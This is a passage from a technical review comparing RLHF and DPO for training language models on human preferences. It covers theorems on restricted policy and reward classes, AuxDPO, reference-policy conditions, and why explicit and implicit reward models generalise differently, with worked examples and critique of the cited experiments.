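The main finding, a gap of about 6 points in both model sizes with three training runs each, is unlikely to be chance. With 600 posts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of posts alone. The gap also agrees with the results of Tang and colleagues on other datasets. But the larger model's results of 60.8 and 59.4 per cent are too close to show which starting point is better, and the test with extra prompts could have missed a real gain of a point or two.

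Using GPT-4o as the judge matters less for this question than it would for a claim about summary quality, because the theorems apply to any source of preferences, whether or not those preferences reflect quality. Where GPT-4o also labelled the training data, the judge and the rater have the same preferences, which makes the comparison cleaner. In the main experiment, however, people supplied the comparisons and GPT-4o judged the results, so an online policy could gain by moving towards something that GPT-4o prefers but the original raters did not care about.

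Varying the amount of data also tests the hypothesis. With unlimited comparisons, offline training would no longer need a simple reward to help it, so the gap should vanish. An earlier version of the paper reported a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew. The main experiment shows a gap of about 6 points between the same two methods, and the later version omits the test. A constant gap is compatible with the hypothesis if even the full dataset is far too small, as Swamy and colleagues suggest, but it does not support the hypothesis.

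The hypothesis also predicts a larger online advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, such as extended conversations or work by AI agents. The experiments cannot test this because they used summaries of at most 53 tokens from models with a few billion parameters. Shi and colleagues proved that, in one constructed setting, training with an explicit reward can require far fewer comparisons than DPO, so the proposed mechanism is possible. It is less certain that this mechanism produced the 6-point gap, because offline training nearly caught up once its data came from the starting policy.

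## What happens when the policy or the reward model cannot express the optimum

The 2025 theorems require the reward model and the policy to express the same functions. The two networks can be very different sizes. In 2022, OpenAI trained a 175-billion-parameter policy on the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Shi and colleagues analyse what happens when the two networks can't express the same functions. They judge each method by its value, meaning the RLHF objective $J$ computed with the raters' true reward instead of the fitted one. They first assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

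### A model that can change only its first word

Take the question about the Moon again, with the reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and $\beta=1$, but suppose raters care much more about the explanation, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 5. Suppose also that training can change how often the model starts with "No" but not what it writes after that. The available policies are

$$\pi_\theta\;\propto\;\big(0.5,\;\;0.3\,e^{\theta},\;\;0.2\,e^{\theta}\big).$$

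The best unrestricted policy gives the longer answer 96 per cent of the time. This model can give it at most 40 per cent, because it always gives "No" and the longer answer in the ratio 3 to 2.

DPO has to match two preferences with one number. Raters choose "No" over "Yes" 73.1 per cent of the time and the longer answer over "Yes" 99.3 per cent of the time, but the implicit reward gap is $\theta$ in both cases. If the pairs come from the reference policy, 60 per cent of the comparisons with "Yes" involve "No" and 40 per cent involve the longer answer. The best fit is therefore

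$$\sigma(\theta)=0.6\times0.731+0.4\times0.993=0.836,\qquad\theta=1.63.$$

RLHF with an unrestricted reward model first recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 5. Responses that start with "No" then have an average reward of $0.6\times1+0.4\times5=2.6$. If $p=\sigma(\theta)$ is the probability of starting with "No", the objective is $2.6\,p$ minus the KL divergence between $p$ and one half, which is largest at $\theta=2.60$.

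Applying the same restriction to the reward model means that it must give "No" and the longer answer equal rewards. That makes four cases, with these values:

| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| Free | Restricted | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Restricted | Free | 1.93 | 3.43 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 1.93 | 1.93 |

Shi and colleagues prove that the results in the first three rows hold in general. If both classes contain the optimum, the methods perform equally well. If only the policy class lacks it, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because it recovers the true reward and then finds the best available policy. If only the reward class lacks it, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it finds the true optimum without needing a reward model. In the last row both methods end at $\theta=1.63$, as Proposition 6 implies when the classes match.

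### Averaging choices or averaging rewards

For a pair of completions, write $\Delta r^*$ for the true reward gap and $\Delta\hat r$ for the policy's implicit reward gap. Shi and colleagues show that, up to constants, each pair contributes the following to the two gradients:

$$\text{DPO: }\big[\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r)\big]\nabla\Delta\hat r,\qquad\text{RLHF: }\big[\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r\big]\nabla\Delta\hat r.$$

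RLHF averages its error term over pairs of responses sampled from the current policy. If the policy can match every reward gap between responses, the error terms for DPO and RLHF are both zero at the optimum. If it can't, DPO balances errors in the predicted choice probabilities, while RLHF balances errors in reward.

The sigmoid is nearly flat for large reward gaps, so DPO responds little to how much better a very good answer is. If the longer answer's reward rose from 5 to 10, $\theta$ would rise from 2.60 to 4.60 under RLHF but only from 1.63 to 1.65 under DPO.

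Fresh samples don't solve this, because the restricted model always produces "No" and the longer answer in the ratio 3 to 2, so online DPO also stops at 1.63. Shi and colleagues also consider PILAF, a sampling scheme that draws more pairs with large implicit gaps to offset the flattening. PILAF brings the DPO gradient close to the RLHF gradient when the fitted gaps are already nearly right. It changes nothing in the Moon example, because both kinds of comparison have the same implicit gap. Shi and colleagues found numerically that PILAF also fails in another example with a restricted policy.

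### When neither class contains the optimum

If both classes fall short and they don't match, either method can win. Shi and colleagues show this with a policy that has one weight, three possible answers and a uniform reference policy:

$$\pi_\theta\;\propto\;\big(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\big).$$

Raising $\theta$ makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.1$. DPO stays at $\theta=0$, with a value of 0.667, because the first two answers are equally good and the data favour raising and lowering $\theta$ equally. Now suppose RLHF's reward class contains only one function, which wrongly scores the first answer above the second. RLHF ends at $\theta=1$ with a value of 0.729, which is higher because favouring either good answer takes probability away from the bad one.

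Shi and colleagues conclude that the gap between the methods reflects the quality of their explicit or implicit rewards. But "quality" can't mean how well a reward fits the raters' choices, because the reward that fits worse here gives the better policy. They also give an example where a richer reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO, although the difference in value is only about five millionths.

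Online DPO can outperform both RLHF and offline DPO even when the policy and reward model classes match. Consider the same one-weight policy with $\theta$ limited to between $-2$ and 2, $\beta=1$, and rewards of 24, 12 and 0 for the three answers. Comparisons that involve the first answer push $\theta$ up. Comparisons between the second and third push it down, because raters nearly always choose the second, and only a lower $\theta$ makes that answer more likely. Offline, these opposing comparisons are a third of the informative data, and both DPO and RLHF stop at about $\theta=0.76$, with a value of 15.6. Online, the model produces the second answer less often as $\theta$ rises, so the opposing comparisons become rare and training continues to $\theta=2$, where the value is 20.3.

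This is consistent with Proposition 6 because online DPO gets different data in this analysis, where the raters themselves judge the new samples. RLHF would also reach $\theta=2$ if it fitted its reward model to those new comparisons. The result therefore can't explain why online DPO won in the experiments by Swamy and colleagues, where a reward model fitted to the old comparisons labeled the new samples.

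### Freezing half of a network

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, and ran each experiment three times. They ran SFT on 5,000 examples from a safety dataset and treated an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer.

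RLHF beat DPO when the reward was perfect and the policy was half-frozen, but lost to DPO when the reward model was weak and the policy was fully trained. RLHF also did worse when both the reward model and the policy were weak, which the paper attributes to how weak the reward model was.

The weak-reward result was nearly inevitable because DPO trained online with exact preference probabilities from the true scorer, while RLHF had to use a reward model fitted to a separate preference dataset. The two methods therefore differed in the information they had access to as well as in what they could express.

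The test with the half-frozen policy is fairer because both methods learned from the true scorer. The RLHF runs fitted reward gaps by squared error on the model's own samples instead of using PPO, so they differed from online DPO mainly in not using the sigmoid. But RLHF also gained a clear advantage with a fully trained policy when Shi and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 4. Some of its lead with frozen layers could therefore come from slow or unstable optimisation rather than a limit on what the policy could express.

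They also cite larger studies in support, including the film-review experiment in which DPO beat PPO, and suggest that PPO's reward model was weak. But a weak reward model can't explain why DPO also beat PPO when PPO trained on the true classifier scores.

### How a sparse reward becomes a dense policy

With limited data, the methods can differ even if the policy and reward model classes both contain the optimum, because a policy has to learn the soft Q-function, which combines the reward with the reference policy.

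Suppose a two-word reply earns a reward of 1 if its second word is "sorry" and 0 otherwise. A reward model needs only one weight, on that word. To express the optimum, a policy must also account for how likely "sorry" is to follow each possible first word. If the reference policy continues with "sorry" 90 per cent of the time after "So", 50 per cent after "I'm" and 10 per cent after "We're", then with $\beta=1$ the soft values of those first words are 0.93, 0.62 and 0.16. The policy needs a separate soft value for each first word, and all of these values change if the reference policy does.

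Shi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about two-token answers. Each token has $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect the reward of the first token, and $k$ is much smaller than $d$. The optimal weights for the first token are

$$\theta_{\text{reward}}=r_{\text{sparse}},\qquad \theta_{\text{policy}}=r_{\text{sparse}}+r_{\text{dense}},$$

where $r_{\text{dense}}$ represents the soft value of the second token and can involve all $d$ features. They measure error as the mean squared error of the fitted reward gaps on $n$ comparisons. For reward learning with a penalty that favours sparse weights, the error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. For DPO, it is at least of order $d/n$.

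The first expression is smaller only when

$$n<\frac{d^2}{k\log d}.$$

The theorem also requires $n$ to be at least of order $d$. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, and ignoring constants, it shows an advantage for reward learning only between about 1,000 and 29,000 comparisons. At 5,000 comparisons, the bounds are 0.08 for reward learning and 0.20 for DPO. At 100,000, they are 0.019 and 0.010, so the theorem no longer shows an advantage. A reward learner can still match DPO's rate there by dropping the sparsity penalty, which also gives an error of order $d/n$. Sharper bounds for sparse problems, of order $k\log d/n$, hold under stronger conditions on the data. If one of those applied here, reward learning would keep its advantage for every $n$.

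For the value of the final policy, RLHF is guaranteed to do better over a much narrower range of sample sizes. The upper bound on RLHF's shortfall is of order $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$, while the lower bound for DPO is still of order $d/n$, ignoring factors that depend on the data. In the same example, RLHF's bound is smaller than DPO's only up to about 3,000 comparisons.

The lower bound for DPO also depends on treating $r_{\text{dense}}$ as unknown, although the reference policy and the features determine it completely in this construction. A DPO learner could calculate $r_{\text{dense}}$, subtract it and apply the sparsity penalty to what remains, which would give it the same guarantee as reward learning. The calculation is a sum over the vocabulary when the answer has two tokens, but for a long answer it becomes a sum over every possible continuation, which is too large to compute. The comparisons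 therefore contain enough information for either method, and DPO's disadvantage is computational, as it was in the argument by Swamy and colleagues.

In earlier bounds too, which method has the smaller error depends on the number of comparisons, $n$. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) compares the methods for rewards that are linear in $d$ known features and policies whose log probabilities are linear in them, up to normalisation. In the summary by Shi and colleagues, the statistical error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for RLHF and $d/(\beta n)$ for DPO. Ignoring constants, DPO's is smaller once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$, which is 100,000 comparisons for 1,000 features and $\beta=0.1$. If the reward class doesn't contain the true reward, both methods have an additional error. RLHF's comes from the error in the best reward it can express, and DPO's comes from the gap between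 its optimal policy and the ideal one.

Shi and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and found that explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the dataset shrank, for judgements of both quality and safety. This result is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't show that the raters' reward was sparse.

### A projection that depends on which pairs people compare

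Gopalan and colleagues describe the same failure geometrically. A policy class can express only some implicit rewards. If $\mathcal R^\beta$ is the set of those rewards and $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$, then with a single prompt and unlimited data DPO finds

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R^\beta}\sum_{y,y'}n_{y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(y\succ y')\,\big\|\,P_r(y\succ y')\big).$$

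This is a forward KL projection of the true reward onto the rewards that the policy class can express, although Gopalan and colleagues call it a reverse KL projection. If $\mathcal R^\beta$ contains the true reward, the counts don't affect DPO's result as long as the comparisons link all the answers. If it doesn't, the result depends on the counts. In the first-word example, DPO reaches $\theta=1$ if people compare "Yes" only with "No", and $\theta=5$ if they compare it only with the longer answer. It reaches RLHF's 2.60 only if about 76 per cent of the comparisons with "Yes" involve the longer answer.

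DPO can even make a policy worse. Gopalan and colleagues use the policy $(e^\theta,e^{-\theta},1)$ with rewards 1, 2 and 0, so the second answer is the best. Suppose people compare the first and third answers 1,000 times as often as any other pair. DPO then mostly tries to raise the first answer above the third, and it can do that only by making the second less likely. With $\beta=1$:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average reward |
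|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| RLHF with a free reward model | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

RLHF avoids the problem because, with unlimited data, a free reward model recovers all three rewards however unequal the counts are.

The reference policy here covers every answer equally, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that coverage is not enough to make DPO reliable. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' bound, which multiplies a coverage constant by the error of the fitted reward. In this example the coverage constant is small, but the error is large and more data won't reduce it.

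### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, based on the fact that some features of a reward have no effect on a restricted policy. In the first-word example, reinforcement learning uses only the average reward after "No", so the rewards (0, 1, 5) and (0, 2.6, 2.6) lead to the same policy. DPO would work better if it fitted the second set of rewards, which the policy can express, but its loss doesn't treat the difference between the two sets as irrelevant.

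AuxDPO gives each completion an extra number, $\delta(y)$, and fits the comparisons with the implicit reward plus $\delta$. A constraint stops $\delta$ from absorbing anything the policy could have learned:

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=0.$$

If $\delta$ were used as a reward, it would not push the policy away from the reference. After training, the developer keeps the policy and discards $\delta$.

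In the first-word example, set $\delta=0$ for "Yes". The constraint then becomes $0.3\,\delta_2+0.2\,\delta_3=0$. To fit the comparisons exactly, AuxDPO needs $\theta+\delta_2=1$ and $\theta+\delta_3=5$. The only solution is $\delta_2=-1.6$, $\delta_3=2.4$ and $\theta=2.6$, and RLHF reaches the same $\theta$.

The match is generally approximate, because the constraint describes the policy class only near the reference policy. The guarantee by Gopalan and colleagues therefore applies when $\beta$ is large and the policy moves little. In their example with rewards 1, 2 and 0, AuxDPO at $\beta=1$ gives $\theta=-0.5$, while RLHF gives about $-1.0$. AuxDPO moves $\theta$ in the right direction and raises the average reward to 1.20, but it moves $\theta$ only about half as far as RLHF does.

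The AuxDPO experiments used models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. After training on a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1 per cent with DPO and 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO. When training used questions from the test's own dataset, the scores were 46.6 per cent with DPO and 52.0 per cent with AuxDPO.

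The gains are large, but it is not clear that the theory explains them. A model with billions of weights has far more weights than the dataset has completions, so enforcing the constraint exactly on the sampled completions would usually force every $\delta$ to zero and turn AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce it only loosely within each batch and add a term that keeps $\delta$ away from zero. The extra numbers might help in another way, for example by absorbing mislabelled comparisons. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when only a few weights could change, which fits the theory. But the experiments include no RLHF runs, so they don't show whether AuxDPO gets closer to RLHF.

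### Does equivalence need a good reference policy?

The failures so far come from limited data or from limits on what a model can express. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF can differ even without either. Their Theorem 3.5 states that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every comparison in the data satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

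This is the earlier requirement that the RLHF optimum rank the preferred completion first. The 2023 result for unrestricted policies has no such condition.

Yang and colleagues make different assumptions about the data in the two halves of their proof. To show that the condition is sufficient, they assume that raters choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the worse completion sometimes wins. The RLHF optimum then minimises the DPO loss, whether or not the condition holds. To show that the condition is necessary, they count only comparisons that the better completion wins. Moving the policy further towards that completion then always lowers the DPO loss, again whether or not the condition holds.

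The table gives the probability (in per cent) of the better completion in the two earlier examples, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=1$.

| Reference policy | RLHF with the true reward | DPO, labels in both directions | DPO, better completion always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent, condition holds | 73 | 73 | 100 |
| 10 per cent, condition fails | 23 | 23 | 100 |

The condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for the methods to agree. In both rows, they agree when there are labels in both directions and disagree when the labels are one-sided.

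Theorem 3.5 conflicts with the 2023 result if it is read as a statement about optimal policies, and the 2023 result is correct. The conflict disappears if "equivalent" also requires the shared optimum to rank completions as the raters do. Yang and colleagues sometimes write as if they mean this, and they accept in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO works for any reference policy.

They found that 45.5 per cent of the comparisons in a standard dataset violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$. The log ratio on the left of the inequality had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term on the right averaged 0.2. So whether a pair meets the condition depends almost entirely on which text is more probable under the reference policy. When a text runs to hundreds of tokens, its probability can depend on length or wording as easily as on quality.

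Yang and colleagues also weakened reference policies by training them on rejected answers. Starting from these policies, DPO won 15 to 17 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. Their own method, which adds a margin in favour of the preferred completion, won 24 to 28 per cent. A poor reference policy is a practical problem for DPO, but exact RLHF with the same reference policy and the same $\beta$ would have the same problem. The experiments did not include an RLHF run.

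## Why two reward models built on one network generalise differently

In practice, the closest case to the matching reward and policy classes in the equivalence theorems is a single network used as both a reward model and a policy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained two copies of one language model on the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss, changing only the reward formula. The explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the vector that the network computes after reading the prompt and the whole answer. The implicit reward model uses the reward formula from DPO.

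They measured accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Earlier work, including the validation results of Swamy and colleagues, had found explicit reward models more accurate than implicit ones. Razin and colleagues argue that one natural explanation for this gap is wrong. It holds that if writing correct answers is harder than recognising them, an implicit reward is harder to learn, because it belongs to a policy and raising a correct answer's reward also makes the policy more likely to write that answer.

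### Recognising a correct answer without being able to write one

Suppose every answer to a prompt is either correct or incorrect, and let $C(x)$ be the set of correct ones. A reward verifies with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. By Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues, an implicit reward can do this even though its policy satisfies

$$\pi(C(x)\mid x)\;\le\;e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x)\mid x).$$

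The proof uses the soft-optimal policy for a reward of $\delta$ for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. Its implicit reward is this reward minus a constant for each prompt, so the margin is exactly $\delta$. The policy multiplies each correct answer's reference probability by $e^{\delta/\beta}/Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is greater than 1, that probability grows by less than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference policy needs an impractical number of attempts to find a correct answer, the new policy may too.

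The factor is constant in that it doesn't grow with problem length, but it can be enormous, for example if the reference policy answers correctly once in a million attempts.

| Margin divided by β | Factor | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003 per cent |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2 per cent |
| 20 | 485 million | 99.8 per cent |

No other policy with the same margin can do worse than this. A margin of $\delta$ means that the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every correct answer is at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the ratio for any incorrect one, so the odds of a correct answer must rise by at least that factor. When the margin is small compared with $\beta$, a policy can therefore verify answers without being able to generate correct ones. When the margin is large, a policy that verifies against every possible wrong answer will usually generate correct answers too.

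Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit each vertex exactly once. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs, each with 10 vertices and at least one Hamiltonian cycle. In each comparison, the chosen answer was a vertex ordering that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected answer was one that did not. They trained the billion-parameter Pythia model and averaged the results over three runs.

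| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training graphs | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on test graphs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The test accuracies differ by about three graphs out of 200, which is not evidence that the implicit reward is better. The policy's score of zero is more informative, since it means the policy never produced a cycle in its one attempt at each graph, even on the graphs it had trained on.

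The experiment tested an easier task than verification as the theorem defines it, because both answers in every comparison were orderings of the vertices. Training could move probability to text that is not an ordering, and the accuracy score would not reflect it. This probably matters, because $\beta$ was 0.01, so a reward gap of 0.2 is 20 times $\beta$. The rejected orderings may also have been easy to spot, because a random ordering in graphs like these uses about six edges that don't exist, and a rough count of missing edges would be enough to reject it. Even so, the implicit reward model was as accurate as the explicit one on unseen graphs, in a task chosen to make writing an answer much harder than judging one.

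### Where an update goes

Razin and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how one training step changes the rewards of other answers. To simplify the algebra, they freeze the network's hidden representations, the vectors it computes from the text read so far. The explicit reward is $u\cdot h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ is the representation of prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and training changes only the vector $u$. The implicit reward comes from the next-token logits, and training changes only the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary.

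Take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a comparison $(x,y_w,y_l)$, and let $g=\sigma(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w))$, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The explicit reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta g\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\;h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big\rangle.$$

The change depends only on representations. An answer gains reward if its representation is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's, whatever words it uses. The implicit reward changes, up to terms of order $\eta^2$, by

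$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta g\beta^2\Big[S(y_w)-S(y_l)\Big],\qquad S(v)=\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(v)\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\,h(x,v_{<l})\big\rangle,$$

where

$$\rho_{k,l}(v)=\mathbb 1[\bar y_k=v_l]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l})-\pi(v_l\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_a\pi(a\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(a\mid x,v_{<l}).$$

The coefficient $\rho$ compares token $k$ of the new answer with token $l$ of the training answer. It is positive if the tokens are the same. If they differ, it can be negative, most likely when each token would have been a plausible choice in the other's place. Synonyms meet this condition, so a paraphrase can lose reward because it resembles the chosen answer.

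In a simple example, a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and there are four possible one-token answers. Raters prefer "yes" to "no". The prompt's representation has length 1, and each answer's representation has two coordinates, the first of which records agreement: $(1,0)$ for "yes", $(-1,0)$ for "no", $(0.9,0.4)$ for "sure" and $(-0.9,0.4)$ for "nope". The table gives the change in reward after one step on the comparison of "yes" with "no", in units of $\eta g$ for the explicit model and $\eta g\beta^2$ for the implicit reward.

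| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.5 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| "no" | 0.3 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| "sure" | 0.1 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| "nope" | 0.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The explicit model has learned that agreement is good and applies this to "sure" and "nope", while the implicit reward has learned only about two words. "Sure" and "nope" lose exactly the same small amount because "yes" has taken some of their probability, so the model still favours neither.

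Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues assumes frozen representations, one-token answers and training data that both models can fit perfectly. Under these assumptions, the implicit reward model has an accuracy of exactly 50 per cent on any pair of tokens absent from the training answers, however long it trains, because the matrix rows for those tokens never change. With enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every pair that is ranked correctly by the linear rule separating chosen from rejected training answers by the widest margin. How well that rule works on new pairs depends on whether the pretrained representations place answers with similar meanings close together. Razin and colleagues also cite Im and Li, who proved that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the answers stay the same.

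The two models generalise differently because the explicit model takes the last token of an answer as input, while the policy only predicts it. The network represents a good deal of the meaning of "sure" when the word is an input, but the implicit reward for a one-token answer doesn't use that representation. In a longer answer, the policy takes each token as input before predicting the next, so the disadvantage should be smaller.

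None of this contradicts the equivalence theorems, because there is no finite optimum for them to compare when a model can fit every comparison perfectly. The data also don't determine the rewards of unseen tokens. Many solutions are therefore possible, and the one a network approaches depends on how gradient descent updates its weights, which the theorems don't cover.

### A paraphrase test with hand-written answers

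Razin and colleagues next trained all the weights of four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts came from a dataset of statements about personality, 80 for training and 40 for testing. The chosen answers expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected answers expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward scored 100 per cent on these answers, including on new prompts. On reworded answers, the explicit rewards still scored 100 per cent, but the implicit rewards scored about 2 per cent.

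A score of 2 per cent is far below the 50 per cent that Theorem 2 predicts and that guessing would give. The wording of the answers may explain the gap. Both agreeing paraphrases start with "My response would be", and half of the original rejected answers also start with "My". Training lowers the probability of "My" as an opening word, which reduces the reward for the agreeing paraphrases. The disagreeing paraphrases start with "I lean toward", and none of the original answers starts with "I". The test therefore shows that implicit rewards can depend on wording rather than meaning. How far the score falls below 50 per cent probably depends heavily on these openings, and different ones might have pushed it above 50.

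### Six models under paraphrase, translation and new subjects

The larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three training runs for each model. One set of reward models was trained on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat. GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers in 200 test pairs with as little overlap in wording as possible, and also translated them into French and Spanish. Other test pairs came from RewardMATH, which contains mathematics solutions, and from the mathematics and programming parts of RewardBench. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

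| Test set, after training on chat | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, original wording | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench programming | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit model beat the implicit reward in all 18 comparisons between runs on the original chat pairs, and in all 18 on the paraphrased pairs. On new subjects the implicit reward did as well or better, with a lead of 22 points on RewardBench mathematics. The claim that explicit reward models generalise better is therefore too broad a summary of these results.

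Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording. The explicit model's higher accuracy under changed wording supports this, but the drops in accuracy support it less clearly. Paraphrasing cut the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7. Translation into French cut the explicit model's accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 3.0, and the results for Spanish were similar. Translation replaces nearly every word, so a reward that relied on particular tokens should have lost the most accuracy there. The implicit reward had less accuracy above chance to lose, but this explains only part of the difference, since in French it kept about four fifths of its advantage over guessing and the explicit model kept less than three fifths.

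Most of the explicit model's lead already appears on the original wording. Razin and colleagues reply that an ordinary test set also differs in wording from the training set, though its answers are similar in meaning. That is plausible, but it makes their account harder to test, because a gap on either familiar or reworded data would then support it.

The difference was much clearer after training on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH. Both rewards scored 97 per cent on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench mathematics the explicit model scored 98.8 per cent and the implicit reward 51.5, barely better than guessing. The implicit reward trained on chat had scored 73.7 on the same pairs, so training on mathematics left it worse at judging mathematics than training on chat did. Reliance on cues specific to the RewardMATH solutions would explain this well. On programming, the implicit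 reward again scored higher, with 74.0 per cent against the explicit model's 60.4.

Several checks narrow down the cause. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Razin and colleagues found the same pattern after removing the reference policy from the implicit reward. The pattern also persisted when the explicit model averaged the representations of all the answer's tokens instead of using only the last, and when they varied the learning rate and $\beta$.

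They also tried a generative reward model, which is given the answer and asked whether it is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the reward. Like the implicit reward, this reward comes from next-token probabilities, with no scalar output layer, but the model behaved like the explicit one. It scored 71.4 per cent on the original chat pairs, 66.7 on the paraphrases, and, after training on RewardMATH, 91.8 on RewardBench mathematics. The added linear layer therefore doesn't explain why explicit models are more accurate. A likelier cause is that both successful designs process the finished answer before scoring it. A little doubt remains because the generative model was also trained with a different loss.

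### Larger gaps between rewards

Explicit models also separated answers more widely. On the chat pairs, the average gap between two rewards was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit rewards. This could help reinforcement learning even if both kinds of reward ranked answers equally well. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

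$$\Big(\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

If the reward barely distinguishes the answers that the starting policy is likely to write, the objective is nearly flat and training is slow. Cutting the variance of the reward across these answers to an eighth doubles the lower bound on training time. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be slower than training with an inaccurate one. The optimum stays the same, so this is another way real training can depart from the theorems without contradicting them.

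The link to explicit models is indirect, because the measured gaps are between answers in a dataset, while the theorem concerns answers sampled from the policy. It also can't explain why online training did better in the summarisation experiments, because, as Swamy and colleagues point out, the policy there never received the sizes of the reward gaps.

### How much of the simple-reward explanation survives

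Swamy and colleagues hypothesise that a simple reward takes fewer comparisons to learn than its optimal policy. They also use this hypothesis to explain why explicit reward models do better than implicit ones on held-out comparisons, arguing that fitting an implicit reward still faces the statistical difficulty of learning to generate.

If that means a policy must become good at generating correct responses before its implicit reward can distinguish them from incorrect ones, the Hamiltonian-cycle policy is a counterexample. Razin and colleagues limit their conclusion to reward accuracy. They accept that a generation-verification gap may still help explain why policies trained with RLHF outperform those trained with DPO, and suggest reliance on particular tokens as another possible cause.

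The claim about data is harder to dismiss. Theorem 1 establishes that a suitable policy exists, and leaves open how many comparisons a network needs to find it. Written token by token, the policy in the proof has to encode a soft value for every partial answer $s$:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\Big(1+p(s)\big(e^{\delta/\beta}-1\big)\Big),$$

where $p(s)$ is the chance that the reference policy, continuing from $s$, ends at a correct answer. Suppose that chance is one in a million at the start. With a margin equal to $\beta$, the starting value is 0.0000017 times $\beta$, so the policy can leave its early tokens almost untouched and adjust only those near the end, where success or failure is nearly settled. With a margin of 20 times $\beta$, the starting value is 6.2 times $\beta$. Every early token then matters, and the policy has to know how each one changes the chance of success, which amounts to planning.

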